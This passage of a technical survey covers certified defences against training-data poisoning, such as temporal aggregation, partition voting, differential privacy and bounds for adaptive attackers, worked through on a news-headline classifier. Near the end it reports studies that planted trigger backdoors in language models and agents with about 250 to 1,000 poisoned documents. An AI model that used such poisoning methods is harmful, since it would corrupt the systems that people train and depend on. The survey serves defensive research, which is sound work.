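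| Headlines | Clean accuracy, w = 1 month | Clean accuracy, w = 12 months | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 categories | 54.09% | 53.15% | −0.94 |
| World News | 59.00% | 25.56% | −33.44 |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% | +14.98 |

With twelve times as much training data, the model made about 860 more mistakes over the 35 months. Without drift in the headlines, the error from scarce data should have shrunk by a factor of about √12, or 3.5. Drift in the older headlines evidently added slightly more error than the extra data removed.

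A longer window has opposite effects on the two categories, as the theory would predict for different drift rates. College is a small category, so one month supplies few examples and a longer window helps. Older data makes predictions for World News much worse, perhaps partly because HuffPost also used the labels WorldPost and The WorldPost. A twelve-month window could then contain many similar stories under those labels, which would train the model to give what is now the wrong answer. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that window length hardly matters, and would miss the drop of more than half in World News.

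The theory explains the direction of these effects but not their size. Even for a yes-or-no question such as "Is this headline about politics?", linear rules on 768 features have d = 769, and one month of data gives √(769/2,703) = 0.53. An excess error of 53 percentage points is no guarantee, yet the one-month model is far better than guessing because real headlines are much easier to learn from than the worst case the formula covers.

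### What the certificates required

On this stream, the short one-month window has the higher clean accuracy on average, and it also allows the longest certified duration. Protection reduces accuracy mainly through the number of voters, because the votes of old models count as much as those of new ones.

With w = 1 and k = 24, Wang and Feizi report certified protection against attacks that began 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted 6 to 9 months. These are ranges because, as the attacker's budget grows, fewer headlines qualify. Both measures are close to their theoretical maximum of 12 months, so the voters must have agreed strongly on the qualifying headlines.

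The level of agreement required among voters can be calculated from the recount, assuming that only one wrong label gets any votes and that ties go to the correct one. A certified earliness of eight months requires at least 12 of the 16 oldest voters to choose the correct label, and 11 months requires at least 12 of the 13 oldest. A certified duration of six months requires at least 12 correct votes among the 18 that remain after removing *any* six neighbouring voters, and nine months requires at least 12 of the remaining 15. The reported durations are shorter than the earliness values because a certificate for a given duration also has to cover every attack of the same earliness.

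With a longer window, the same level of agreement among the voters certifies a prediction only against shorter attacks. At w = 6, a six-month attack exposes 11 of the 24 voters, so 12 of the other 13 must be correct. A nine-month attack exposes 14, more than half, so the headline cannot be certified even if all the voters agree.

Adding voters reduced clean accuracy only slightly on this benchmark, even though the oldest of 24 voters has learned only from headlines two years old. This is probably because voting also uses more data, about 65,000 headlines across the 24 voters. Each one-month voter learns about 31,500 weights from roughly 2,700 headlines, so many of its mistakes reflect chance patterns in that month's headlines. The other voters make different mistakes, and a majority vote cancels some of them. For most categories, this gain seems to make up for the age of the older models.

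It would not help with headlines whose correct category has recently changed, such as those about the television star who ran for office. Overall accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy on these headlines for the same reason it hid the drop in World News.

### Why one news site cannot settle the tradeoff

The robust fraction cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is only about one half here. It could be higher on a task with 95% accuracy, but users would also notice the loss of a few points far more.

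The fixed RoBERTa features also make the accuracy loss from short windows look small. They already encode general English, so a month of headlines is needed only to learn the categories. A network trained from scratch on each window would probably lose much more accuracy when the window shrank from twelve months to one.

The loss of accuracy depends mostly on how fast the data drifts. On HuffPost, old headlines became irrelevant fast enough that discarding them did not reduce accuracy on average. If the data in the earlier example with d = 10 drifted a hundred times more slowly, at Δ = 0.00001, the best window would grow from 136 samples to about 2,900, with a bound of 0.09. A defender who kept the window at 136 samples to limit poison would have a bound of 0.27, three times as high.

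## What if the attacker is always present but adds only a few samples?

Certificates based on time don't protect the news site from someone who plants one headline every two days for years, because every monthly model trains on about 15 planted headlines. About 90 headlines arrive each day, so this attacker supplies only about 0.6% of them. To guarantee anything in this case, the defender has to limit the number of poisoned samples in the window instead of their dates.

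### One vote per poisoned sample

Deep Partition Aggregation, the method of Levine and Feizi from which temporal aggregation derives, gives a guarantee of this kind. Applied to the data in one window, it has four steps:

1. Compute a whole number from the content of each sample with a fixed rule, called a hash function. Divide it by K, and let the remainder decide which of K parts the sample joins.
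2. Train one model on each part, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Label each input by a vote among the K models, breaking ties in a fixed order.
4. Certify the label against a number of poisoned samples equal to half the winner's lead, rounded down.

A planted or deleted headline changes only one part, so it can switch at most one vote and reduce the lead by at most two. With V(c) votes for the winner and V(a) for a rival, the label survives up to

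(V(c) − V(a) − t) / 2

insertions and removals, rounded down, where t is 1 if the tie rule prefers the rival and 0 otherwise. The defender computes this for every rival and takes the smallest result. An altered headline counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part from the old one.

The hash must depend only on the sample. If the site assigned headlines to parts in order of arrival, one planted headline would move every later headline to a different part and could change every model. Levine and Feizi hash an image by adding up its pixel values. An attacker who knows the hash can reword a headline until it lands in the part they want. The certificate still holds, because it is computed for the worst case, in which every poisoned sample reaches a different model and switches its vote to the strongest rival.

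Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table is the largest number of insertions and removals for which at least half of the test images were both correctly labelled and certified.

| Training set | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
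| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 images | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

With K parts, the largest possible certificate is K/2, so adding parts raises this limit but leaves each voter with less data. On MNIST, 20 images are enough for a useful voter. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts weakens the voters so much that the certificate shrinks.

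Levine and Feizi got much better results against an attacker who can change only labels. In that setting, every voter could learn from all the images but only from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 vote was 89% accurate, and for at least half of the test images it withstood 392 changed labels. The simulated news site has a similar advantage because RoBERTa learned its features from other text, so planted headlines cannot alter them.

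### Fifty voters and a 30-day window

Suppose the site keeps the last 30 days of headlines, divides them into 50 parts, and gets 38 votes for "politics" and 12 for "travel". Half the lead is 13, so the label is safe against 13 planted headlines, or 12 if ties go to "travel". An attacker who adds one every two days has 15 in the window, which is more than the certificate covers. With a 20-day window, the same attacker has only 10, so a 38 to 12 vote is certified.

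With the shorter window, each of the 50 voters learns from 36 headlines instead of 54, with 41 categories to tell apart, so the voters will probably agree less often. The certificate for ten planted headlines needs a lead of at least 20 votes, so it would still hold if the vote dropped to 35 against 15, but not to 34 against 16.

The site could get the same protection without discarding ten days of data by dividing the 30-day window into 75 parts, each again holding 36 headlines. If the voters agree as often as in the 20-day window, the vote is 57 to 18. That margin certifies the result against up to 19 planted headlines, which is more than the attacker's 15.

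A short calculation explains why the two options are equivalent. Let n be the number of samples each voter learns from, and m the winner's lead as a fraction of all votes. A window of N samples has N/n voters and tolerates mN/(2n) poisoned samples. Dividing by N gives the poisoned share that the vote can tolerate:

ν ≤ m/(2n).

The limit does not depend directly on the window length, and neither does the ν/(1 − ν) ceiling for the centroid detector. With a lead of 52% and 54 headlines per voter, the limit is 0.48%, which is less than the attacker's 0.56%. With 36 headlines per voter, it rises to 0.72%. Against an attacker with a steady share, a shorter window therefore helps only because it makes the parts smaller.

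The longer window with more parts is better against a single burst. If someone plants 15 headlines in one day and then leaves, the 75-part vote withstands them, but the 50-part vote on 20 days tolerates only 13. However, the planted headlines stay in the longer window for ten more days.

A hash spreads each day's headlines over all the parts, so nearly every model has to be retrained whenever the window moves. Each sample is still used only once, so the total amount of training data is the same as for one model. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained all 50 voters in about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. A voter on the news site is only a final layer on shared features, so daily retraining would take little compute.

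### Dividing the data by date and by hash

Temporal aggregation, which trains one new model per period, also certifies robustness to a limited number of poisoned samples. Each sample reaches at most w of the k voters, so s poisoned samples can change at most sw votes. A label that leads by at least 2sw votes is therefore safe, provided it wins ties. If all 24 votes are for the same label, it is safe against up to 12 poisoned samples when w = 1, two when w = 6, and one when w = 12. Wang and Feizi therefore recommend a small w for this kind of attack.

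Twelve samples is few for two years of headlines. The formula above gives such a small number because each voter learns from a whole month of data, about 2,700 headlines. Even if all voters agree, the tolerated share is 1/5,400, or about 0.02%.

A site could also split each month's headlines into five parts by hash. Over 24 months, this would give 120 voters, each trained on about 540 headlines from a single month. One planted headline reaches one voter, so a unanimous vote tolerates 60 planted headlines instead of 12. The certificate for time barely changes, because an attack of τ months still reaches the same fraction of voters, 5τ of 120. A unanimous label still withstands an attack of 12 months with unlimited samples. Each month the site trains five new models, each on a fifth of that month's data, and keeps the old ones.

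Wang and Feizi do not test such a grid, but both guarantees follow from the proofs for the two votes. The grid also gives a certificate against an attacker limited to s samples and τ months, who can reach at most s or 5τ voters, whichever is smaller.

The grid would still fail against the attacker who plants a headline every two days, because a look-back of 24 months contains about 360 of them. To tolerate that many, the site would have to split each month into 30 parts of 90 headlines each, and the vote would have to be unanimous. Protecting against slow poisoning as well as sudden floods therefore requires very small training sets.

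### Improvements to the vote, 2020 to 2023

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets every sample train several voters instead of one. A poisoned sample can then change several votes, but a hash determines which ones, and some of them may already be for the rival. The defender counts the damage in the worst groups of voters that an attacker could reach, which gives larger certificates than assuming every lost vote was for the winner. Temporal aggregation with w > 1 has the same structure, with dates in place of the hash, so the same kind of count should tighten its certificates on the number of poisoned samples.

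Run-off Election adds a second round between the two labels with the most votes, and votes for other labels are reassigned to whichever of the two each voter ranks higher. Suppose 50 voters split 20 for "politics", 14 for "world news" and 16 for other categories. The first-round lead of six certifies the prediction against three poisoned samples. If 12 of those 16 voters rank "politics" above "world news", the second round ends 32 to 18, and half the lead is seven. The final certificate can be smaller than seven, because it must also rule out attacks that bring a stronger rival into the second round.

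Bagging trains each voter on a random subset of the data, and the subsets may overlap. The defender can therefore choose the number of voters and the size of their training sets independently, whereas in a partition the number of parts times their size must equal the size of the training set. Bagging also allows randomized learners, but its guarantees are probabilistic, as Wang and Feizi note. Levine and Feizi found that, for the median image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first bagging certificates were smaller than their own.

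### Bounding the training process itself

In all these voting schemes, a voter counts as lost once it has received any poison. The alternative is to train one ordinary model and calculate how far poison could have moved its parameters. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024, last revised June 2026), Sosnin, Müller and colleagues do this for networks trained by gradient descent. This standard method repeatedly takes a batch of samples and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error on that batch.

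The defender starts with the untrained network, whose parameters the attacker cannot affect. At every training step, the defender bounds each sample's contribution over all parameter values the attacker could have produced so far. For each parameter separately, the defender then assumes the attacker altered the samples where this does the most damage, and widens that parameter's range accordingly. After training, the defender checks whether any parameters in the final range would change the label of a given headline.

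If the attacker can insert arbitrary samples, the trainer also has to *clip* (cap the size of) each sample's contribution. Otherwise one extreme sample could move the parameters any distance. Tighter clipping gives stronger certificates but can reduce clean accuracy.

The attacker's budget is the number of samples they can poison *per batch*. This is inconvenient when a window is split into many batches, because all the poisoned samples could fall into one of them. A site with 2,700 headlines in its window could train on all of them as a single batch, making the per-batch and per-window budgets equal. Large batches also suit the method because they dilute a fixed number of poisoned samples.

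Sosnin and colleagues took a model that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans and fine-tuned its final layers to recognize a new, rare abnormality. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing that abnormality. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. On MNIST with changed labels, however, the method never beat a partition vote among 3,000 models.

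The method usually takes less than twice as long as normal training and needs only one model, so it would be easy to rerun on every window. But the ranges widen with each step and each layer, so useful guarantees often require fewer passes over the data than usual. The guarantees are also much weaker with many classes than with two, so a spam filter is a better candidate than a classifier with 41 categories.

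### Random subsets, noise and privacy

The framework of Rose and Oprea, from October 2026, combines bagging with optional noise on the data and includes several older methods as special cases. It bounds the *f-divergence* between the randomized data with and without the attack. An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and total variation is one example. The framework then checks whether any vote within that distance of the observed one would put the runner-up ahead.

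To calculate the bound, Rose and Oprea group the possible subsets by the number of poisoned samples they contain. If P(s) is the probability that a subset contains s of them, and δ(s) the divergence when it does, the total divergence is at most

P(1)δ(1) + P(2)δ(2) + P(3)δ(3) + …

Under total variation, every δ(s) is 1 without noise. Adding Gaussian noise as large as the distance the attacker may move each sample lowers δ(1) to 0.38, so a subset with one poisoned sample is no longer a complete loss.

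In the 30-day window, with random subsets of 54 headlines and no noise, an attacker who has replaced 13 of the 2,700 headlines has at least one in a given subset with probability 1 − (1 − 13/2,700)⁵⁴, or 23%. The winner's share of the vote can fall by at most 23 points and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount, so a label that wins by 76% to 24% keeps its lead. With the same vote shares, the partition vote tolerates only six replacements, because each counts as two changes.

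This certificate allows replacements but not insertions or deletions. It can still cover the typical attacker on a news site, who adds headlines, if the site defines its window as the last 2,700 headlines instead of the last 30 days. Each planted headline then pushes out the oldest honest one, so 13 insertions amount to 13 replacements. The order of the headlines doesn't matter, because the subsets are random. Rose and Oprea do not discuss this case, but it follows from their theorem. For a partition vote, a window of fixed length in days is better, because a planted headline then counts as one change instead of two.

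The main obstacle is the number of models to train. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 per experiment on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, because vote shares estimated from a small ensemble are imprecise. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, strong noise on images and labels produced certificates for up to 3.5% of the training set.

Differential privacy offers certificates that do cover insertions and deletions. It is a property of randomized training methods, under which adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. In its simplest form, the probability changes by a factor of at most e^λ, where λ is the privacy loss. After R changes the factor is at most e^(Rλ). If training produces a model that answers "politics" with probability 76% and "travel" with probability 24%, "politics" stays ahead as long as

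0.76 × e^(−Rλ) > 0.24 × e^(Rλ),

which means that Rλ must be below 0.576. Tolerating 15 planted headlines requires a privacy loss of at most 0.038 per headline. That is a demanding requirement, because a smaller loss needs more noise.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces this simple rule with a much finer calculation. It covers DP-SGD, a standard training method that picks each batch at random, clips each sample's contribution and adds noise to the sum. The paper treats each training step as a randomized procedure, uses existing software for measuring privacy loss to combine the steps, and converts the result into a certificate against up to R added or removed samples. The certificate depends on probabilities over the randomness of training, and estimating them for a single headline generally requires training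 many models.

| Method | What the attacker may do | Example of a certified number | Work for each new window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition vote (Levine and Feizi) | Insert or remove samples | 9 of 50,000 on CIFAR-10, 509 of 60,000 on MNIST | K small models, which share the data of one |
| Temporal aggregation (Wang and Feizi) | Insert or remove samples | At most 12 with 24 voters and w = 1 | One model |
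| Certified gradient training (Sosnin and colleagues) | Change, insert or remove a number of samples per batch | About 600 labels per batch of 6,000, on a two-class task | One training run of up to about twice the usual length |
| Random subsets and noise (Rose and Oprea) | Replace samples | Up to 3.5% of the training set, on a two-class task | 1,000 to 10,000 small models |
| Differentially private training | Insert or remove samples | 15 at a privacy loss of 0.038, by the simple rule | Many noisy training runs |

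The certified numbers come from different tasks and attackers, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The partition vote looks like the most practical choice for a site that has shared features and can train final layers with little compute. Where training takes a lot of compute, only temporal aggregation and certified gradient training are feasible.

### How much poison could any defence tolerate?

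A better vote or a tighter proof can raise these numbers only up to a point. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to label an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N, ignoring constant factors.

The argument uses two possible worlds in which the right answer for the input differs. Let δ be the total variation distance between the data in the two worlds. Telling the worlds apart with reasonable confidence takes at least about 1/δ clean samples, since each sample adds at most δ to the learner's advantage. An attacker can make data from the first world look exactly like data from the second by changing, on average, δN of the N samples. So the attacker needs fewer poisoned samples to corrupt the answer when the question is harder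 to learn from clean data.

For example, if headlines fall into 41 equally common categories, a world in which the names "travel" and "politics" are exchanged would differ from the original in only about 2 in 41 labels. An attacker who swaps those labels makes the two worlds indistinguishable, even to a learner with perfect features.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this kind of task, for pure memorization, and for classes that form round Gaussian clouds. They did not prove it in general, and their setting has no drift. If the conjecture holds, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, because its limit of m/(2n) has the same form. Getting stronger certificates would then require a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues trained the voters on randomly altered copies of their images, a common way to learn more from a small training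 set. This doubled the certified number of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB, at about the same accuracy.

Chornomaz and colleagues' bound on the error under targeted poisoning, about √(dν), also does not depend on the size of the training set. They illustrate it with a coin. A learner sees many tosses and has to predict one more. The attacker knows the outcome of that toss and may alter a share ν of the others. A good learner must usually predict heads if the chance of heads is √ν above one half, and tails if it is √ν below. Somewhere between these two points, shifting the apparent chance of heads by ν must change the prediction with a probability of order √ν. For ν = 1%, this adds an error of the order of 10 percentage points. The same paper proves that, for every learner, some fixed data source keeps the error at this level for infinitely many training set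 sizes. A longer window therefore does not generally protect against targeted poisoning of a constant share of the samples.

Exact robustness can also be hard to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives one chosen input the attacker's label. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast exact method. They instead divide the data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results, which gives a lower bound on the true number. In a set of handwritten digits, they found that changing two of thousands of training labels could cause one 0 to be classified as a 4.

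### A number of documents or a share of the data?

The limits above concern the best possible defence. For models trained without any defence, the practical question is whether more clean data makes an attack harder. The largest experiments on this come from a 2025 collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker could use about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

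They trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The team measured success by comparing how unpredictable a model's output was with and without the trigger. An increase above 50 on their scale meant visibly broken text, and 250 documents produced increases above 200 at every model size. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes gave similar results.

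A second set of experiments used a trigger that makes a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The same was true in experiments that fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

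One plausible reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against the behaviour the attacker wants to teach. This would also explain why the finding differs from the sketch in which honest data dilute a fixed number of poisoned samples, since dilution works when honest and poisoned samples disagree about the same inputs.

For a defender choosing a window, it matters a great deal whether an attack needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of samples. If it needs a 1% share, an attacker who supplies 0.56% of the headlines fails whatever the window length. If it needs 250 samples, the same attacker succeeds after 500 days against a model that keeps all its data, however many honest headlines arrive. With a 30-day window, the attacker never has more than 15 samples in the training set. A window thus limits slow accumulation, which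 extra clean data cannot do, but it doesn't stop someone who plants 250 samples in one week.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. Anthropic restricts its finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden commands, and also finds that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. But none of its backdoors worked with fewer than 750 examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* became more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off.

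These thresholds suggest that a vote may protect against much more poison than its certificate guarantees. An attacker has to change 14 voters to overturn a vote of 38 to 12. If each voter takes more than 100 poisoned samples to change, as the language models tested by Souly and colleagues did, the attack needs over 1,400 samples instead of the 14 assumed in the certificate. Nobody seems to have tested this on language models, and training 50 of them on separate parts of the data would leave each with only 2% of the text.

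## What if the attacker watches the model and adapts?

An *adaptive attacker* observes the model as it learns and chooses each poisoned sample accordingly, whereas a *static* attacker chooses all of them before training starts. For example, someone who plants headlines on a news site can read the labels the site gives to new stories and, if ten planted headlines have no effect, word the next ten differently. A certificate from 2025 bounds the average harm that an adaptive attacker can do to a simple model that never stops learning. Many certificates for static attacks also cover adaptive ones, but proofs that rely on random draws need more care.

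### What an attacker gains from timing and feedback

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacked linear classifiers that update after every sample. Their attacker knew all 400 samples and their order in advance, and could alter a limited number of them. On tasks that included recognizing spam and telling handwritten 1s from 7s, attacks that exploited the order of the data lowered accuracy more than flipping labels did, and more than an attack designed for ordinary training, which ignores order.

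The best time to attack depended on how quickly the influence of earlier samples faded. When only the final model mattered and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream. When every model produced during training mattered, the attacks generally moved towards the start, where a poisoned sample can damage more models. Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early samples largely determined the result. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few samples, such as averaging the parameters from the second half of training.

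In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020) studied an attacker who sees each sample as it arrives and can alter it, but doesn't know what will come next. They treated the attack as a control problem and found near-optimal attacks with standard control methods and reinforcement learning. They also bounded how much the attacker loses by not knowing the true data sequence.

Wang and Chaudhuri showed that knowing the order of the data helps an attacker. Bose and colleagues overstate this result when they cite both papers as evidence that adaptive attackers can be much more powerful than static ones. If training is deterministic and the attacker knows all the honest data in advance, watching the model adds nothing, because the attacker can compute every future model beforehand. Feedback helps only when the attacker is uncertain about something, such as the next honest headline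 or a random choice during training.

### An attacker who reacts at every step

The certificate of Bose and colleagues covers learners that update after each data point. If θ stands for the current parameters and z for the new point, the next parameters are

θ′ = F(θ, z).

At each step, the attacker uses everything that has happened so far to choose a poisoned point from a fixed set of allowed points. The learner receives that point with probability ν, and otherwise receives a clean point from a fixed distribution. The attacker can't control when a poisoned point gets through, so this model excludes an attacker who saves up poisoned points and releases them all at once.

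This is a *Markov decision process*, a game in which a player repeatedly sees a state, picks an action and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. Here the states are the possible parameters and the actions are the poisoned points. At every step the attacker earns ℓ(θ), the harm done by a model with parameters θ, and wants the highest long-run average. The attacker can achieve this by choosing each poisoned point based only on the current parameters, with no memory of earlier steps.

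To find the best strategy, one can ask how the attacker should divide the time among states and actions. Let q(θ, z) be the long-run share of steps on which the parameters are θ and the attacker has prepared z. The average harm is the sum of q(θ, z)ℓ(θ) over all combinations. The shares must add up to 1, and the model must arrive at each state as often as it leaves it:

sum over θ and z of q(θ, z) P(θ′ | θ, z) = sum over z of q(θ′, z), for every θ′,

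where P(θ′ | θ, z) is the probability of moving to θ′. The objective and the constraints are all linear in q, so this is a *linear programme*. Computers solve such problems routinely, but this one has a constraint for every possible setting of the parameters, which is infinitely many.

### An upper bound from any function λ

Bose and colleagues avoid solving the programme. They choose a function λ that assigns a number to each setting of the parameters, and prove that

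average harm ≤ the largest value, over all θ and all allowed z, of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ).

E[λ(θ′)] is the expected value of λ after the next update. The proof uses the fact that, in the long run, the model arrives at each state as often as it leaves it, so the average of λ is the same before and after an update. Adding E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) to the harm at every step therefore doesn't change the long-run average harm, which can't exceed the largest value of that sum.

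This is an example of *weak duality*, where a suitable second problem gives an upper bound on the first. Any λ gives a valid bound, but most of these bounds are too loose to be useful. Under further conditions, the bound from the best λ equals the harm the strongest attacker can do.

λ(θ) can be thought of as the future harm already stored in the parameters. An attack can raise the harm now or store up harm for later, and the formula counts both. For a finite stream of T steps, the same argument adds at most the range of λ divided by T to the bound, so the start of the stream matters less as T grows.

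### The average of a stream, worked through

The simplest case is a learner that estimates the mean of a stream of numbers by moving a fraction η of the way towards each new one:

θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz.

Kloft and Laskov's average-out rule has the same form, with η = 1/w. A number that arrived j steps before the latest one has weight η(1 − η)ʲ in the estimate, so its weight falls to about 37% of its initial value after 1/η steps. With η = 0.01, the estimate depends mostly on roughly the last 100 numbers.

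Let the true mean be 0, let the attacker send any number within a distance R of it, and let the harm be the displacement θ itself. Take λ(θ) = θ/η. This is the stored harm exactly, because a displacement of θ leaves (1 − η)θ after one step, (1 − η)²θ after two, and so on, which adds up to θ/η. The expected next value of the estimate is (1 − η)θ + ηνz, since honest numbers average 0. The quantity to maximize is then

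[(1 − η)θ + ηνz]/η + θ − θ/η = νz,

which is at most νR. An attacker who always sends R achieves this, so the bound is exact. With ν = 5% and R = 3, the average estimate can't move by more than 0.15, whether the learner remembers ten numbers or ten thousand.

The same result holds for a true sliding window, although Bose and colleagues don't discuss that case. Let the state be the last w numbers, and let λ be the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the fraction of its time in the window that remains. Every poisoned number adds z/w to the estimate for w steps, or z in total, so the bound is again νR. As with Kloft and Laskov's detector, the bound doesn't depend on the window length.

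The limit here differs from their ν/(1 − ν) because their accepted region moves with the model. At ν = 5%, the limits are close: 0.05 times the region's radius with a fixed region and 0.053 times with their moving region. At ν = 90%, they are 0.9 and 9 times the radius. A fixed region therefore protects much better against an attacker who supplies most of the data, but the defender has to know roughly where the honest data lie, and the region may exclude honest data if they drift.

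### When watching helps

An attacker who wants to push this estimate in one direction gains nothing by watching it, because the best attack is to send R every time. Watching helps if the attacker wants a large *squared* error, which is how Bose and colleagues measure harm for means. The estimate fluctuates by chance, so an attacker who sees it can add to the error by sending R when it is too high and −R when it is too low.

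For this kind of harm they take λ to be quadratic. In one dimension, with honest numbers of variance 1, λ(θ) = aθ² and the best choice of a, their bound becomes

(√p + √(p + u))², where p = [(1 − η)νR/(2 − η)]² and u = η(νR² + 1 − ν)/(2 − η).

With ν = 5% and R = 3, this gives:

| Learning rate η | Approximate memory | Squared error without an attack | Attacker who always sends R | Certified limit for any adaptive attacker |
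|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.0050 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.0005 | 0.0232 | 0.0239 |

With a memory of ten steps, an adaptive attacker can do at most 30% more harm than one who doesn't watch the model. With a memory of 1,000 steps, the advantage is at most 3%, because a long memory averages out the chance errors an adaptive attacker exploits. These figures are for one very simple learner, but they suggest that adapting doesn't always help the attacker much.

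### Tuning a learner with its certificate

Bose and colleagues also use the certificate to design learners. They choose the settings, such as the learning rate, that minimize

clean loss + κ × certificate,

where clean loss is the average loss when nobody attacks. A larger κ gives more weight to the worst case. Computing either term requires knowing the honest data, which an operator doesn't have in advance, so they average the sum over a collection of similar tasks and hope that the chosen settings carry over to the new one.

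This criterion does not account for drift in the stream. In the table, both the clean loss and the certificate fall as the memory gets longer, so the criterion would select the slowest learner available. That is reasonable if the honest distribution never changes, as the framework assumes. But on the news site, a very slow learner would still be reproducing the categories of 2013 in 2017, and neither term would reflect the resulting error.

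### Tests on means, images and chatbot ratings

In the first experiment, the learner estimated means in 20 dimensions and added Gaussian noise to each update as a defence. Bose and colleagues tuned the noise on 10 randomly drawn distributions and tested it on 50 others against an adaptive attacker. They compared noise that could vary by direction, equal noise in all directions, and no noise. They report that their defence did significantly better than no defence.

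This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, in which noise only adds to the certificate. The update is linear and the harm is a squared distance, so by Jensen's inequality independent noise can't lower the worst-case error. The improvement may therefore depend on the particular attacker simulated. The paper's formula for the clean loss also leaves out the randomness of the honest data and the build-up of noise over successive updates. At η = 0.01, it underestimates the increase in clean loss from added noise by a factor of about 50. Neither problem affects the bound itself.

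The other experiments used linear classifiers for two classes. The learner minimizes the *hinge loss*, which is zero when an answer is correct by a large enough margin and at least 1 when it is wrong. A certified average loss of 0.2 therefore also limits the error rate to 20%. Before each update, the learner shrinks its parameters slightly, so old samples gradually lose influence. This *regularization* also keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of zero, whatever the attacker does. Finding the largest value in the bound is harder here, because a sample changes the model only if its loss is above zero. Bose and colleagues replace these on-off conditions with looser ones, which makes the certificate easier to compute but less tight.

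The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of samples poisoned. A pretrained network reduced each image to 30 numbers. For the model that told 1s from 7s, the learning rate and regularization strength were chosen from five values each by testing on other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. The attacker either flipped labels or used the model's current parameters to compute a damaging sample, in one large step or several small ones.

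The loss under the best of these attacks always stayed below the certificate. The loss under the strongest possible attack lies between the two, so a large gap could mean either a loose certificate or a weak attack. The certificate applies only to the sample of honest data used to compute it, and results on a different test set could differ somewhat.

The last experiment was on *reward models*, which learn from human ratings to score a chatbot's answers. Developers then use these models to train the chatbot. Anyone who rates answers could try to skew such a model, for instance to favour a political party. Bose and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of answers rated from 0 to 4, and trained linear models to predict helpfulness and correctness from 30 features. Poorly chosen settings had high certificates and also did badly under actual attacks, which suggests that the certificate can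 help compare settings even where it isn't tight.

The theorem applies to any update rule, but so far Bose and colleagues can compute useful bounds only for means and linear classifiers. They argue that their analysis extends to linear classifiers with many classes, which would include the final layer of the headline classifier. But the calculation would be far larger, because a quadratic λ has about 496 million coefficients for the squares and products of that classifier's 31,500 weights, compared with about 500 for the 31 parameters in their experiments. They suggest that AI systems might help to find good functions λ, since such systems have already helped to find similar functions in the study of stability.

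The certificate also limits only the long-run average, so the model could still have a bad week if, by chance, a larger share of the poison than usual gets through.

### Do certificates for static attacks cover adaptive ones?

The proof for temporal aggregation gives a stronger guarantee than Bose and colleagues' description of the attacker implies. They call the attacker in Wang and Feizi's framework static because it poisons a dataset all at once, even if the samples carry different dates. That would mean temporal aggregation offers no guarantee against someone who plants headlines in November, studies the November model, and designs the December headlines accordingly.

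A certificate for a headline covers every dataset that an attacker could make from the honest data S within the budget. However the attacker adapts, the site holds some dataset S′ at the end of December. If every sample that the attacker inserted or removed dates from November or December, S′ is one of the datasets covered for an earliness of two months. Training is deterministic, so the label depends only on S′, and the certificate holds regardless of how the attacker arrived at S′.

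For example, suppose the attacker has ten possible batches for November and ten for December. A static attacker picks one of the 100 combinations in advance. An adaptive attacker sees the effect of the November batch before picking the December one, but still ends up with one of the same 100 combinations. If none of them changes the label, the adaptive attacker can't change it either.

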